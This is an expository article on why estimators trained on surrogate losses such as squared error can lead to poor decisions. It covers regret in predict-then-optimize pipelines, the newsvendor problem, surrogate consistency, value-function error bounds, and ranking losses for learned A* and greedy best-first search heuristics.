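# Surrogate loss and task performance: when a well-fitted estimator leads to poor decisions

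## What does it mean for a surrogate loss to serve a decision?

In machine learning, a surrogate loss is a quantity that people minimise in training in place of the one they care about. This substitution is routine. For example, a delivery firm that wants short routes trains a model to forecast travel times, and an investment fund that wants a good portfolio trains one to forecast returns. Training scores each model by how close its forecasts are to the recorded numbers, but forecasts that are closer on average do not always lead to better routes or portfolios. The same substitution occurs in automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions and a learned function estimates how far each situation is from the goal.

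The estimator is the learned component whose output feeds a decision. Depending on the field, it may be a cost predictor, a heuristic, a value function or a reward model.

### From data to outcome

Each past case in the data pairs features z, known in advance (the hour, the weather), with the true numbers c, observed later (the travel time on every road). Training fits an estimator m to these cases, which then predicts ĉ = m(z) for a new case. A decision rule treats the prediction as true and picks x(ĉ), the option with the lowest predicted objective value. For the delivery firm, this rule is a shortest-path solver. The outcome is f(x(ĉ), c), the chosen option's objective value under the true numbers. Operations researchers call this pipeline "predict, then optimize", and Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, describes it as still dominant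 in many applications.

A regression loss penalises the distance between predicted and true numbers. The usual one is mean squared error, the average of (ĉ − c)² over the cases. Task loss is the true cost of the decision actually taken, f(x(ĉ), c). Regret subtracts the cost of the best available decision:

regret = f(x(ĉ), c) − f(x(c), c)

A regret of zero means that nobody could have chosen better, even knowing the true values. The subtracted term does not depend on the prediction, so minimising regret is equivalent to minimising task loss, as the survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) notes.

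Regret and squared error depend on different features of a prediction. If the firm's model predicted every travel time as twice its true value, its squared error would be large, but it would still pick the shortest route. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) propose regret as a loss for training cost predictors and point out that multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number leaves regret unchanged. A prediction with no error leads to a decision with no regret, but Mandi and colleagues add that no real model predicts every case without error. Among models with some error, the one with the least squared error need not have the least regret.

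### Why people train on a surrogate

Even when regret is what matters, it is hard to minimise directly, mostly for a practical reason. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the loss, and this needs a loss with a slope. Regret as a function of the predictions is flat nearly everywhere. If one predicted travel time shifts by a second, the shortest route almost always stays the same, and so does the regret. Occasionally the shift changes the route, and the regret jumps.

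Smoothing the decision problem, an obvious remedy, can still leave regret constant over large regions of the predictions, where its gradient is zero. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) shows this for linear programs (problems with a linear cost and linear constraints) to which researchers add a small quadratic term so that the solution varies continuously.

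Computing regret during training can also be slow, because it means solving the decision problem once for every training case on every pass through the data. If each solution takes one second, 100 passes through 10,000 cases take more than eleven days. A faster solver doesn't always make exact minimisation feasible. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that yes-or-no classification, with one point lost for each wrong label, is a special case of regret minimisation, and finding the exact minimum for that problem is intractable in many settings.

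Squared error avoids all of this. It is smooth, takes little compute and requires no solver. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial on when prediction models fail, also gives a theoretical justification for it. When the cost of a decision is linear in the unknown numbers, the best decision depends only on their average given the features, which is also the prediction that minimises expected squared error. A model with enough flexibility and data would therefore get both the forecast and the decision right. Problems arise when a model is not flexible enough or has too little data, as is the case for most models in practice.

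A surrogate can also be something other than a regression loss. For example, Elmachtoub and Grigas built SPO+, an upper bound on regret that, unlike regret itself, has usable slopes. Any surrogate serves a decision to the extent that lowering it also lowers the task loss.

### Two roads

A small example shows how the two can diverge. A driver chooses between two roads. The first always has a cost of 1. The second has a cost of Q, which varies from day to day and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The right policy is to take the second road exactly when Q is below 1, which gives an average cost of 0.75.

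Predictor A's predictions are always 0.1 too low, so its squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 every day. The driver takes the second road whenever the prediction is below 1, which happens when Q is below 1.1. This choice is wrong only when Q is between 1 and 1.1. That happens on 5% of days, and the regret on those days averages 0.05, so the expected regret is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

Predictor B is exact when Q is at most 1.5 and too high by 1 when Q is above that. Q is above 1.5 on a quarter of all days, so the mean squared error is 0.25. On those days the second road is already the worse choice, and the error only makes it look worse. The driver still correctly takes the fixed road, so expected regret is zero.

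So B has twenty-five times the squared error of A and makes better decisions. The harm from using A is only about a third of one percent of the driver's costs, but the example shows that ranking predictors by squared error can reverse their ranking by decision quality. Moving B's mistake gives a case with more at stake. Predictor C adds 1 whenever Q lies between 0.5 and 1 and is exact otherwise. Its mean squared error is 0.25, so squared error can't distinguish it from B, but C makes the driver avoid the second road on days when it is the cheaper one, and the expected regret is 0.0625.

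Squared error can still be useful here. For predictors that underestimate by a constant d (up to 1), the squared error is d² and the regret is d²/4, so reducing one reduces the other. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy and decision quality are not inherently at odds. A more accurate predictor can lead to worse decisions when the predictors' errors differ in where they fall as well as in size.

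Ordinary curve-fitting can lead to much the same situation as predictor B. Liu gives an example with two routes, one with a fixed cost of 1 and one whose cost depends on a feature x, such as the weather. That cost follows a curve, but the model is a straight line. The least-squares line fits the data well but puts the switch between routes at x = 4, when it should be around x = 1. A line that fits visibly worse puts the switch in the right place. Elmachtoub and Grigas have a similar example with twenty data points and two edges of unknown cost, in which the lines with zero training regret "do not remotely approximate the data". In both examples the model is misspecified, meaning that the family of models does not contain the process that generated the data. A straight line has to be wrong about a curve somewhere, and least squares determines where regardless of how the errors affect the choice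 of route.

### Search on a five-state graph

Learned search heuristics are a harder test for a surrogate loss than the driver's single choice from one prediction, because a search algorithm makes a long series of choices, each depending on the results of earlier ones.

A search problem consists of states, such as positions of a puzzle or places on a map, and moves between them, each with a cost. A small example has a start S, a goal G, and three states K, L and M in between. One route goes from S to K, then to L, then to G, and each move costs 2, for a total of 6. The other goes from S to M at a cost of 3, then from M to G at a cost of 5, for a total of 8.

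The answer is easy to see on a graph this small, but a Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states, too many to list in advance, so a program has to generate them as it goes. It keeps an open list of states that it has generated but not yet explored. Each step, called an expansion, takes a state off that list and generates its successors, the states one move away. The order in which the program takes states off the list determines whether the search finishes quickly or takes too long to be useful.

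Two numbers can guide that order. The first, g, is the cost already paid to reach a state from the start. The second is the heuristic h, an estimate of the cost still to come. The true remaining cost along the cheapest path is the cost-to-goal, h*. Suppose the values are these:

| State | Cost-to-goal h* | Heuristic h |
|---|---|---|
| S | 6 | 4 |
| K | 4 | 3 |
| L | 2 | 2 |
| M | 5 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 0 |

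Greedy best-first search (GBFS) always expands the state with the lowest h and ignores g. It first expands S, which puts K (h = 3) and M (h = 1) on the open list. It then expands M, which adds G (h = 0), takes G, and stops with a path of cost 8 after two expansions.

A* (pronounced "A-star") expands the state with the lowest f = g + h, the estimated cost of a complete path through that state:

| Expansion | State | Open list afterwards, with f = g + h |
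|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | M: 3 + 1 = 4; K: 2 + 3 = 5 |
| 2 | M | K: 5; G: 8 + 0 = 8 |
| 3 | K | L: 4 + 2 = 6; G: 8 |
| 4 | L | G: 6 + 0 = 6, by the cheaper route |

A* then takes G off the list and stops, with the optimal path of cost 6. Like GBFS, it was misled about M at first, but it did not stop when G was on its list at a cost of 8, because K had a lower estimated total cost. Apart from the sorting rule, the two algorithms are nearly identical. Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, write both as one search that sorts by αg + βh, with α = β = 1 for A* and α = 0, β = 1 for GBFS.

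A* found the best path here because the heuristic is admissible, meaning that h never exceeds h* at any state. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced A* in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* and proved there that this condition is enough. Until the search ends, the open list always contains some state on an optimal path with its correct g. Since h does not overestimate, the f of that state is at most the optimal cost. A goal reached by a higher-cost path has a higher f, so A* cannot pick it first. Their example of an admissible heuristic is the airline distance between two cities, since no road can be shorter.

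If h at K is raised from 3 to 7, the f of K becomes 9, and after expanding S and M the search finds G at 8 and stops with the wrong path. This single overestimate makes the path's cost 2 higher than optimal. With h = 5 at K, still an overestimate, the search would have found the optimal path because K would still have come ahead of G. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, prove that if A* may revisit states when it finds a lower-cost path to them, the excess cost of its final path is never more than the largest overestimate along an optimal path. In the example that limit is 3 and the actual excess is 2.

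Learned heuristics typically lose admissibility, and the choice of loss is one reason. Squared error penalises an estimate that is 3 too high as much as one that is 3 too low, though only the high one can make A* miss the optimal path. Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, finds that networks trained with a symmetric loss regularly overestimate. To correct this, Sahay multiplies the penalty on overestimates by 100 and then subtracts a safety margin from every prediction. A heuristic of zero everywhere is admissible but gives no guidance, and lowering estimates by a margin also reduces guidance, which can lead to more expansions.

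A search can be judged by the effort it takes and the cost of the solution it returns. On the five-state graph, GBFS takes less effort than A*, with two expansions against four, but A* finds a path of lower cost. Futuhi and Sturtevant measure solution quality as the cost of the path found minus the cost of the best path, which is regret. Researchers measure effort by expansions, running time, or the share of test problems solved within a time limit. That last measure is common in satisficing planning, where any valid plan is acceptable. GBFS is the usual choice there, although it doesn't guarantee the quality of the plan, and a misleading heuristic can send it through large numbers of irrelevant states. In *GONDOR to the Rescue*, Vernik, Tuisov and Shleyfman (2026) ran the same GBFS algorithm with ten heuristics for each problem domain, all written by the language model GPT-5.1, and allowed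 ten minutes and 8 GB of memory per run. With the best heuristic for each domain, GBFS solved 302 of 400 problems, about 76%. Over all ten heuristics, it succeeded in 2,339 of 4,000 runs, about 58%.

A heuristic fitted to h* by squared error has to do well on both measures, but its training loss includes neither. Minimizing search effort depends on the order of the states on the open list. A perfect ranking always puts the next state of some optimal path strictly ahead of every other state on the list.

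### How a good fit can fail

An estimator can have the wrong target, as when it forecasts average demand for a shop that loses more by running out of stock than by having some left over. Its errors can also fall where they affect the decision, as with predictor C, which is wrong on exactly the days when an error changes the choice of road. Some states may never have entered the training loss. Chrestien and colleagues observe that the usual regression loss covers only states on the optimal path, so the estimate for M, which was 4 too low, would not have affected the loss. When a problem has many equally good solutions, even the exact h* can leave A* with no way to choose among them. Finally, a decision rule that picks the lowest of many predictions tends to pick those that are too low by mistake. This resembles Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal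 once people optimise it.

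## How does prediction error turn into a worse decision?

Prediction error does harm only when it changes the decision. Many problems have a linear objective, which limits how much harm an error of a given size can do. In these problems, the quantity to be minimized is a sum of unknown numbers, each multiplied by an amount that the decision fixes. Choosing the fastest route is an example, since a route's travel time is the sum of the times on its roads. This sum can be written as c·x, where c lists the true values of the unknown numbers and x lists the amounts that multiply them. For a route, x has a 1 for every road on it and a 0 for every other road.

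### A limit on regret

The regret of acting on a prediction ĉ is c·x(ĉ) − c·x(c). Adding and subtracting the same quantity under the predicted costs gives

regret = (c − ĉ)·(x(ĉ) − x(c)) + ĉ·(x(ĉ) − x(c))

The last term is never positive, because x(ĉ) has the lowest cost under ĉ. Dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger. The remaining product is at most the length of one list times the length of the other (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

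regret ≤ ‖ĉ − c‖ × ‖x(ĉ) − x(c)‖ ≤ ‖ĉ − c‖ × D

Here D is the diameter of the feasible set, the largest distance between any two allowed decisions. If the error is zero in every case, the regret is also zero.

Liu gives this proof and notes that it also works for other distance measures, as long as the measure for costs matches the one for decisions. For routes, the largest error on any single road is a convenient measure. Suppose every forecast is within 0.1 minutes of the truth and no route has more than 20 roads. Two routes then differ on at most 40 roads, so the regret is at most 40 × 0.1 = 4 minutes.

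The limit is often far above the actual regret. The driver with two roads has two possible decisions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are √2 apart. For predictor A, which is always 0.1 too low, the formula gives a limit of 0.14 on each day's regret, while the actual average is 0.0025.

### Cones and walls

Suppose a driver must choose among three roads with true costs of 10, 12 and 15. A model that predicts 1, 50 and 51 has an error of 53, measured as a distance, but the driver still takes the best road and has no regret. Another model predicts 11.1, 11 and 15. Its error is only 1.49, but the driver takes the road that costs 12, for a regret of 2. The limit on regret for that prediction is 2.10, just above the actual regret.

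To see how these predictions differ, we can treat each list of costs as a point in space, with one axis per road. The points where a given road is cheapest form a region, and the three regions together fill the space. Multiplying all the costs by the same positive number leaves the cheapest road unchanged, so each region is a cone, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of each of its points. Two cones meet at a wall, where two roads tie for the lowest cost. The prediction of 1, 50 and 51 is far from the true costs but in the same cone, while 11.1, 11 and 15 is just across a wall.

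The same picture holds for any linear objective with a finite number of candidate solutions, including problems with whole-number decisions. Regret is flat nearly everywhere because it can jump only at a wall between cones. Rescaling every predicted cost by the same positive factor keeps the prediction in the same cone, so regret doesn't change. In the two-road problem, the first road's cost is known to be 1, so doubling only the forecast for the second road can push the prediction across the wall.

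The prediction error a decision can tolerate is the distance from the true costs to the nearest wall. To calculate it, each rival decision's extra cost is divided by its distance from the best decision, and the smallest result is the tolerance. With true costs of 10, 12 and 15, this is (12 − 10)/√2 = 1.41, so any prediction less than 1.41 from the truth has zero regret. Liu uses the same calculation to decide when to stop collecting data. If all the plausible cost vectors around a prediction lie in one cone, more data may improve the forecast but can't change the decision, so the effort is better spent on cases near a wall.

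Accuracy still matters. Liu also proves that regret never falls as an error grows in a fixed direction away from the truth, so shrinking an error without changing its direction can't increase regret. But retraining a model usually changes the direction of its errors too, and a smaller error in a new direction can put the prediction on the wrong side of a boundary where the optimal decision changes.

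### Why average regret is quadratic

Real costs are noisy, so some regret is unavoidable. Suppose the second road costs either 0 or 1.6, with equal probability, and the driver cannot predict which. Its average cost is 0.8, so the driver should take it. A driver with perfect foresight would take the second road on half of the days, at a cost of 0, and the first road on the others, at a cost of 1, for an average of 0.5. The best possible policy therefore has an average regret of 0.3. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) similarly bounds expected regret by a multiple of the squared error in the model's parameters plus a noise term, which remains even when the parameters are exactly right.

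A better model can reduce only the excess regret, the part above this unavoidable minimum. One can calculate it by treating the average cost given the features, q, as if it were the true cost.

*The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) shows that average excess regret is approximately quadratic in the prediction error when the error is small. Regret in any single case is flat with occasional jumps, but averaging over cases produces a smooth curve, as the two-road problem shows.

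Suppose the prediction is too low by a small amount ε. The driver chooses wrongly only when Q, the true cost of the second road, is between 1 and 1 + ε. If p is the probability density of Q, this happens with a probability of about p(1)ε. The regret on those days is Q − 1, which ranges from 0 to ε and averages about ε/2. Multiplying the two gives

expected regret ≈ p(1)ε × ε/2 = p(1)ε²/2

When Q is uniform between 0 and 2, p(1) is 1/2, which gives the ε²/4 of the original example. If the error varies with Q, only its size at Q = 1, where the two roads tie, matters in the limit.

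For a general linear problem, let the error at q be ε times some vector h(q). Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues prove that

excess regret ≈ (ε²/2) × (sum over walls of the integral of p(q) × ‖d‖ × h⊥(q)² along the wall)

Here p(q) is the density of the average costs at that point on the wall, d is the difference between the two decisions that tie there, and h⊥(q) is the component of h(q) perpendicular to the wall. An error parallel to a wall adds nothing because it can't move the prediction across the wall. Places where three or more decisions tie take up too little space to affect the ε² term.

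A test of the formula used two million cost vectors for each of three feasible sets (a triangle, a pentagon and a cube), added errors of various sizes and measured the excess regret. A quadratic law should give a line with a slope of 2 on a log-log plot, and the measured slopes were between 1.980 and 2.016. The fit worsened as the errors grew, which is expected because the law is an approximation for small errors.

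The formula was also applied to a battery that buys and sells electricity at Californian prices. Two generators produced random price scenarios with the same total variance. The first moved all 24 hourly prices up or down together, and the second moved peak and off-peak prices in opposite directions. A battery earns money from price differences between hours, so the second kind of variation is more likely to change its schedule. A rule based on the formula drew most of the scenarios from the second generator, and regret was 30.8% lower than with an equal split.

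Halving a small error halves the original limit on regret, but under the quadratic law it cuts the average excess regret to about a quarter. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) gives an earlier example with a single threshold, where misplacing the threshold by θ gives an expected regret of exactly θ²/2. A least-squares estimate from n data points is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the regret in this example falls in proportion to 1/n.

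How fast regret falls as predictions improve depends on how often the costs are near a boundary where the best decision changes. Hu and colleagues describe this with an exponent α, defined so that the probability that the best decision beats the next best by less than δ is at most proportional to δ^α. If the prediction error is at most ε everywhere, regret is then at most proportional to ε^(1+α). When costs are spread smoothly across the boundary, as in the two-road problem, α is 1 and the bound is quadratic in ε. With no restriction on near-ties, α is 0 and the bound is linear. If the gap between the best and next-best decisions never falls below some minimum, small enough errors cause no regret.

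All of this concerns small errors. Predictor C, with its errors of 1, is outside the range of the approximation.

### When the average is the wrong target

With a linear objective, the average cost is all that a decision-maker needs to know about an uncertain future. The newsvendor problem, a standard model of inventory, is different. A seller orders stock before knowing demand. Suppose each unit costs 2, each lost sale costs 10, and demand D is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Unsold stock is worthless. The expected cost of ordering w units is the purchase cost plus the expected cost of lost sales:

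2w + 10 × (100 − w)²/200

Mean demand is 50, so a forecast of 50 has the lowest mean squared error. Ordering that amount has an expected cost of 100 + 125 = 225. Expected cost is lowest at w = 80, where it is 160 + 20 = 180. A perfect forecast of mean demand therefore leads to a cost 25% above the minimum, and more data would not reduce it. As a forecast of demand, 80 has about twice the mean squared error of 50 (1,733 against 833).

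Ordering the average demand fails here because the cost isn't linear in demand. Each unit too few costs the seller 8 (the lost sale minus the purchase price saved), while each unit too many costs 2. The best order is the level that demand stays below with probability (10 − 2)/10, which is the 80th percentile. A model can learn this number directly if its training loss is 8 for each unit of underprediction and 2 for each unit of overprediction. That loss differs from the seller's actual cost only by a term that doesn't depend on the order.

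In other problems, no single forecast leads to the best decision. For example, a traveller will need to fly on either Monday or Tuesday, with equal probability. A fixed ticket for one day costs 100, and a traveller who buys the wrong one has to buy another for 100. A flexible ticket costs 120. The expected cost of a fixed ticket is 150, so the flexible one is better. But a traveller who treats a forecast of either day as certain will buy a fixed ticket for that day, so neither forecast leads to the flexible ticket.

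The traveller needs the probability of each day. In general, when the options are few, one can instead predict the expected cost of each, which makes the objective linear again, as Hu and colleagues note. This becomes impractical with very many options.

Liu describes several situations where a single forecast is generally not enough. One is when the decision involves more numbers than the forecast, so the forecast can't determine all of them. Another is when the uncertainty affects which decisions are feasible, since a plan that works for average capacity may be impossible on many days. A third is when some choices come after the uncertainty is resolved, because the best later choice depends on the outcome. The newsvendor with one product is an exception, but for sellers with several products, Liu cites counterexamples in which no point forecast of demand reproduces the best order.

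### Surrogate consistency

A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it also minimises the task loss, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. The modern theory began with yes-or-no classification, where a classifier outputs a number whose sign determines the label. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) asked which surrogates can safely replace the count of wrong labels and introduced the condition now called classification calibration. It requires that the output minimising the expected surrogate have the sign of the more likely label whenever the probability of "yes" is not exactly one half.

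Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan (2020), in *Risk Guarantees for End-to-End Prediction and Optimization Processes*, extended this to optimisation problems whose objective is linear in the unknown numbers. Their version requires that, for any given features, if a prediction's expected surrogate loss is close enough to the minimum, its expected regret is also close to the minimum. They prove that under some technical conditions this is equivalent to a simpler test called Fisher consistency, which requires every prediction that minimises the expected surrogate loss to also minimise the expected regret.

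Squared error passes this test, because its only minimiser is the average cost. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan also give a rate:

excess regret ≤ D × √(excess squared error)

Excess squared error is the amount by which a model's squared error exceeds the lowest value that any function of the features could achieve. The result has been called counter-intuitive because squared error contains no information about the decision problem. The guarantee would hold even with a separate model trained for each cost.

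Other losses can fail the test. Suppose the second road costs 0.8 on 60% of days and 2 on the other 40%, and the driver can't tell in advance which kind of day it is. Its average cost is 1.28, so the driver should take the fixed road, which costs 1. But a model trained with absolute error, a common choice for data with outliers, would learn to predict the median cost of the second road, which is 0.8. The driver would then take the second road every day, for an excess regret of 0.28, even if the model had unlimited training data.

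SPO+ fails in the same way here, although Elmachtoub and Grigas designed it to account for the decision. They proved that it is consistent under certain conditions, one of which is that the costs are distributed symmetrically around their average. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan show that with a single unknown cost and two options, SPO+ bases the decision on the median cost. SPO+ also fails in classification with three or more labels when no label has a probability of at least one half. Squared error is consistent on that problem, and SPO+ did poorly on it in their experiments. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) later derived explicit bounds on excess regret in terms of excess SPO+ loss.

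Consistency can be of little use in practice because it compares a model with the best of all possible functions. If the model is misspecified, its excess squared error never reaches zero, so consistency guarantees little about the resulting decisions. For example, suppose the second road's cost depends on snow, the three kinds of day in the table are equally common, and the model has to be a straight line in the amount of snow (0, 1 or 2).

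| Snow | True cost of second road | Least-squares line | Another line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Light (1) | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Heavy (2) | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1.2 |

The least-squares line has a mean squared error of 0.98, but it makes the driver avoid the second road in light snow, when that road costs less. This adds 0.2 to the cost on a third of all days, and more data would not correct the mistake. The other line leads to the right choice every time, although its mean squared error is 4.87. For the least-squares line, the guarantee only limits the excess regret to √2 × √0.98 = 1.4, which is more than the cost of the fixed road.

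Squared error is consistent throughout this example, but as Hu and colleagues note, regression with a misspecified model may not find the best decision rule that the family of models allows. A larger family helps but usually needs more data to fit.

### A sequence of decisions

Small losses can accumulate when a system makes many decisions in a row. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by collecting rewards, the estimator is often a value function, which estimates the total future reward available from each state if the program acts optimally. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A greedy policy takes the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state.

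Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that if the estimate is within ε of the true value at every state, the greedy policy loses at most

2γε/(1 − γ)

in total discounted reward, compared with the best policy. To see why, let L be the greedy policy's largest loss from any state. At that state, the policy may prefer a worse action because the estimate is ε too high for the state it leads to and ε too low for the state that the best action leads to. Both errors are one step ahead, so this single choice costs at most 2γε. The policy then continues from the next state, where it can lose at most L again, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

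The multiplier is 18 at γ = 0.9 and 198 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, a 1% error in the value function can therefore cause at most a 198% error in the value of the policy, a bound that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as pessimistic but finite. If rewards are never negative, no policy can lose more than 100% of the achievable value, so this bound rules out nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 10%, the value function would have to be accurate to about 0.05%.

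The bound is loose for most problems, as the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) suggest, but some problems reach it exactly. Suppose a machine can keep running in a faulty state at a cost of 1.98 per step, or switch at no cost to a good state where running is always free. The true future cost is zero from both states, because the machine can always switch. Suppose the estimate is 1 too low for the faulty state and 1 too high for the good one. With γ = 0.99, staying appears to cost 1.98 + 0.99 × (−1) = 0.99, and switching appears to cost 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. If the policy breaks the tie the wrong way, the machine stays in the faulty state at every step, for a total discounted cost of 1.98/(1 − 0.99) = 198.

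This example is fragile, because with a slightly smaller error the policy would switch at once and lose nothing. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (2018) proves more generally that, for policies that sometimes act at random to explore, the greedy policy is exactly optimal when the error is below some level. This is the sequential equivalent of a prediction that stays inside its cone.

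The bound is hard to apply to a trained model, partly because ε is the largest error at any state, while regression minimises an average. If a value function is exact at 9,999 states and off by 10 at one, its mean squared error is only 0.01, but ε is 10. Calculating ε also requires the true values, which are usually unknown. One can instead derive a limit from how much the estimate changes after a one-step look-ahead, but at γ = 0.99 this raises the multiplier from 198 to 19,800.

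Singh and Yee warn that a policy can fail completely at its task and still lose little discounted reward. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away and γ is 0.9, the best policy is worth about 0.005 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only about 0.005.

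## What does a search algorithm need from its heuristic?

A greedy policy cannot undo a bad choice caused by a small error in its value function, but a search can return to the states it passed over because it keeps them on the open list. The heuristic affects a search only through the order in which states come off that list, so it can be far from the cost-to-goal h* and still guide the search perfectly, as long as the right state comes first each time.

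### Perfect ranking

Suppose an optimal path from the start to a goal consists of l moves through the states s0, s1, …, sl. A search that returns this path has to expand every state on it except the goal. Chrestien and colleagues call a search strictly optimally efficient if it expands those l states and no others.

Their definition of a perfect ranking describes what this requires of the heuristic. A heuristic h is a perfect ranking on a problem if there is an optimal path for which the following holds at every step i from 1 to l. When the search has expanded s0 to s(i−1) and nothing else, the open list contains si and some other states. For each other state t on the list,

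f(si) < f(t), where f = αg + βh

As before, α = β = 1 gives A* and α = 0, β = 1 gives GBFS.

The paper's example is a tree of eight states. The optimal path runs from s0 through s1 and s2 to the goal, s3. Expanding s0 also generates s4 and s5, and expanding s1 also generates s6 and s7.

| Expanded so far | Next state on the path | Must have a strictly lower f than |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | s1 | s4, s5 |
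| s0, s1 | s2 | s4, s5, s6, s7 |
| s0, s1, s2 | s3 | s4, s5, s6, s7 |

That makes ten inequalities. Chrestien and colleagues list only the six for s1 and s2, but their definition also requires the four for the goal. If s4 came ahead of s3, the search would expand s4 before finishing.

Many comparisons are missing from the table. The states s1 and s2 are never on the open list together, so it doesn't matter which has the lower score, and h may even rise along the solution path. The relative order of s4 to s7 doesn't matter either.

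The theorem is that a search is strictly optimally efficient if and only if its heuristic is a perfect ranking. A short induction shows that a perfect ranking is sufficient. The open list starts with s0 alone, so the search expands s0. Once it has expanded exactly s0 to s(i−1), si has the strictly lowest f, so the search expands si next. It therefore follows the path to the goal in l expansions.

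For the other direction, suppose the search expands only the states of one optimal path. At each step it chose si over everything else on the list, so no other state there had a lower f. Another state could still have had the same f and happened to lose the tie. The theorem must therefore assume that the search is efficient under every tie-breaking rule, a condition the published proof leaves out. *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* (2026) constructs problems in which M + 1 states tie and only one of them leads to the goal, so A* needs anywhere from 2 to M + 2 expansions, depending on the rule.

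Chrestien and colleagues describe the theorem as trivial, and it is close to a restatement of the definition. The theorem is useful because it expresses the condition for efficient search as inequalities that one can check on any solved problem and use for training. It doesn't make the heuristic easier to find. Computing a perfect ranking is as hard as solving the problem, since either can be used to compute the other.

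### Where the exact cost-to-goal fails

Even h* is not always a perfect ranking for GBFS. Chrestien and colleagues give a counterexample with five states, A to E, where A is the start and E is the goal. The route through B has edge costs of 8 and 3, for a total of 11, and the route through C and D has edge costs of 2, 4 and 4, for a total of 10.

| State | g | h* | f = g + h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 3 | 11 |
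| C | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| E, through D | 10 | 0 | 10 |

GBFS expands A and then has to choose between B, with h* = 3, and C, with h* = 8. It expands B, which is close to the goal but has a high cost to reach, then finds E and returns the path of cost 11.

GBFS returns the costlier path here, but it needs only two expansions, while any search that returns the cheaper path needs three. When all moves have positive costs, GBFS with h* never expands a state off the path it returns. After it expands the state with the lowest h* on the list, the next state on the cheapest path from there has an even lower h*, so GBFS continues with that state or another new successor and never goes back to an older one. If all moves cost the same, the path it finds is also the cheapest.

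So h* is a bad heuristic for GBFS only if the task loss is path cost, and people who choose GBFS usually care more about finding any path quickly. Chrestien and colleagues suggest in their appendix that the definition for GBFS should refer to the path that takes the fewest expansions to find, not the lowest-cost path.

With h*, A* expands only A, C and D on this graph, because B has an f-value of 11 and the next state on the optimal path always has an f-value of 10. In general, A* with h* can expand unnecessary states only when their f-values tie with those on the optimal path. GBFS would find the optimal path only if h at B were above 8, assuming the other states keep their exact values. The true value at B is 3, so a regression loss would penalise that change heavily.

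### Counting wrongly ordered pairs

Training towards a perfect ranking needs a loss that measures how far a heuristic is from one. For a state si on the solution path and another state t on the open list at the same step, let

r(si, t) = α(g(si) − g(t)) + β(h(si) − h(t))

This is the difference between their f values. If it is positive, the search would take t first, which is the wrong order. The natural loss is the total number of such pairs over all steps and training problems.

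Like regret, this count is flat nearly everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. Chrestien and colleagues replace it with the logistic function log(1 + e^r), which has a slope everywhere:

| r | Count | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.05 |

The logistic version also penalizes ties, which the count ignores. If h gives every state the same score, no pair in GBFS has r above zero, so the count is zero even though the search has no guidance. The logistic loss adds 0.69 for each tie and more for each wrongly ordered pair. Since no pair can subtract from the total, a total below 0.69 on a training problem means that h is a perfect ranking on that problem, though it doesn't guarantee anything about new problems.

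Computing this loss requires an optimal plan and the states one move away from it, but not the true costs of those neighbouring states. An earlier ranking method, from *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics* (Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2016), did need true costs. It trained linear models to order states by distance from the goal. The paper describes its loss as a proxy for search performance, which its learning algorithms could not optimise directly. The ordering leaves out g, so it suits GBFS but not A*.

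Chrestien and colleagues define a separate version of their loss for each algorithm, because A* adds g to the score and GBFS does not. On the graph from A to E, the relevant pairs compare each of C, D and E with B, and a positive r means that a pair is in the wrong order. With h*, the A* version gives r = −1 for all three pairs, so none is in the wrong order. The GBFS version gives 5, 1 and −3, so the pairs with C and D are in the wrong order.

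If every move costs the same, a perfect ranking for A* is also one for GBFS. Suppose si should come next and t is also on the open list. The search generated t either together with si or earlier, so t is at most as many moves from the start, and g(t) ≤ g(si). A perfect ranking for A* requires g(t) + h(t) > g(si) + h(si), and therefore

h(t) − h(si) > g(si) − g(t) ≥ 0

which is what GBFS needs. The graph from A to E shows why equal costs matter, since B and C appear at the same step but B costs 6 more to reach.

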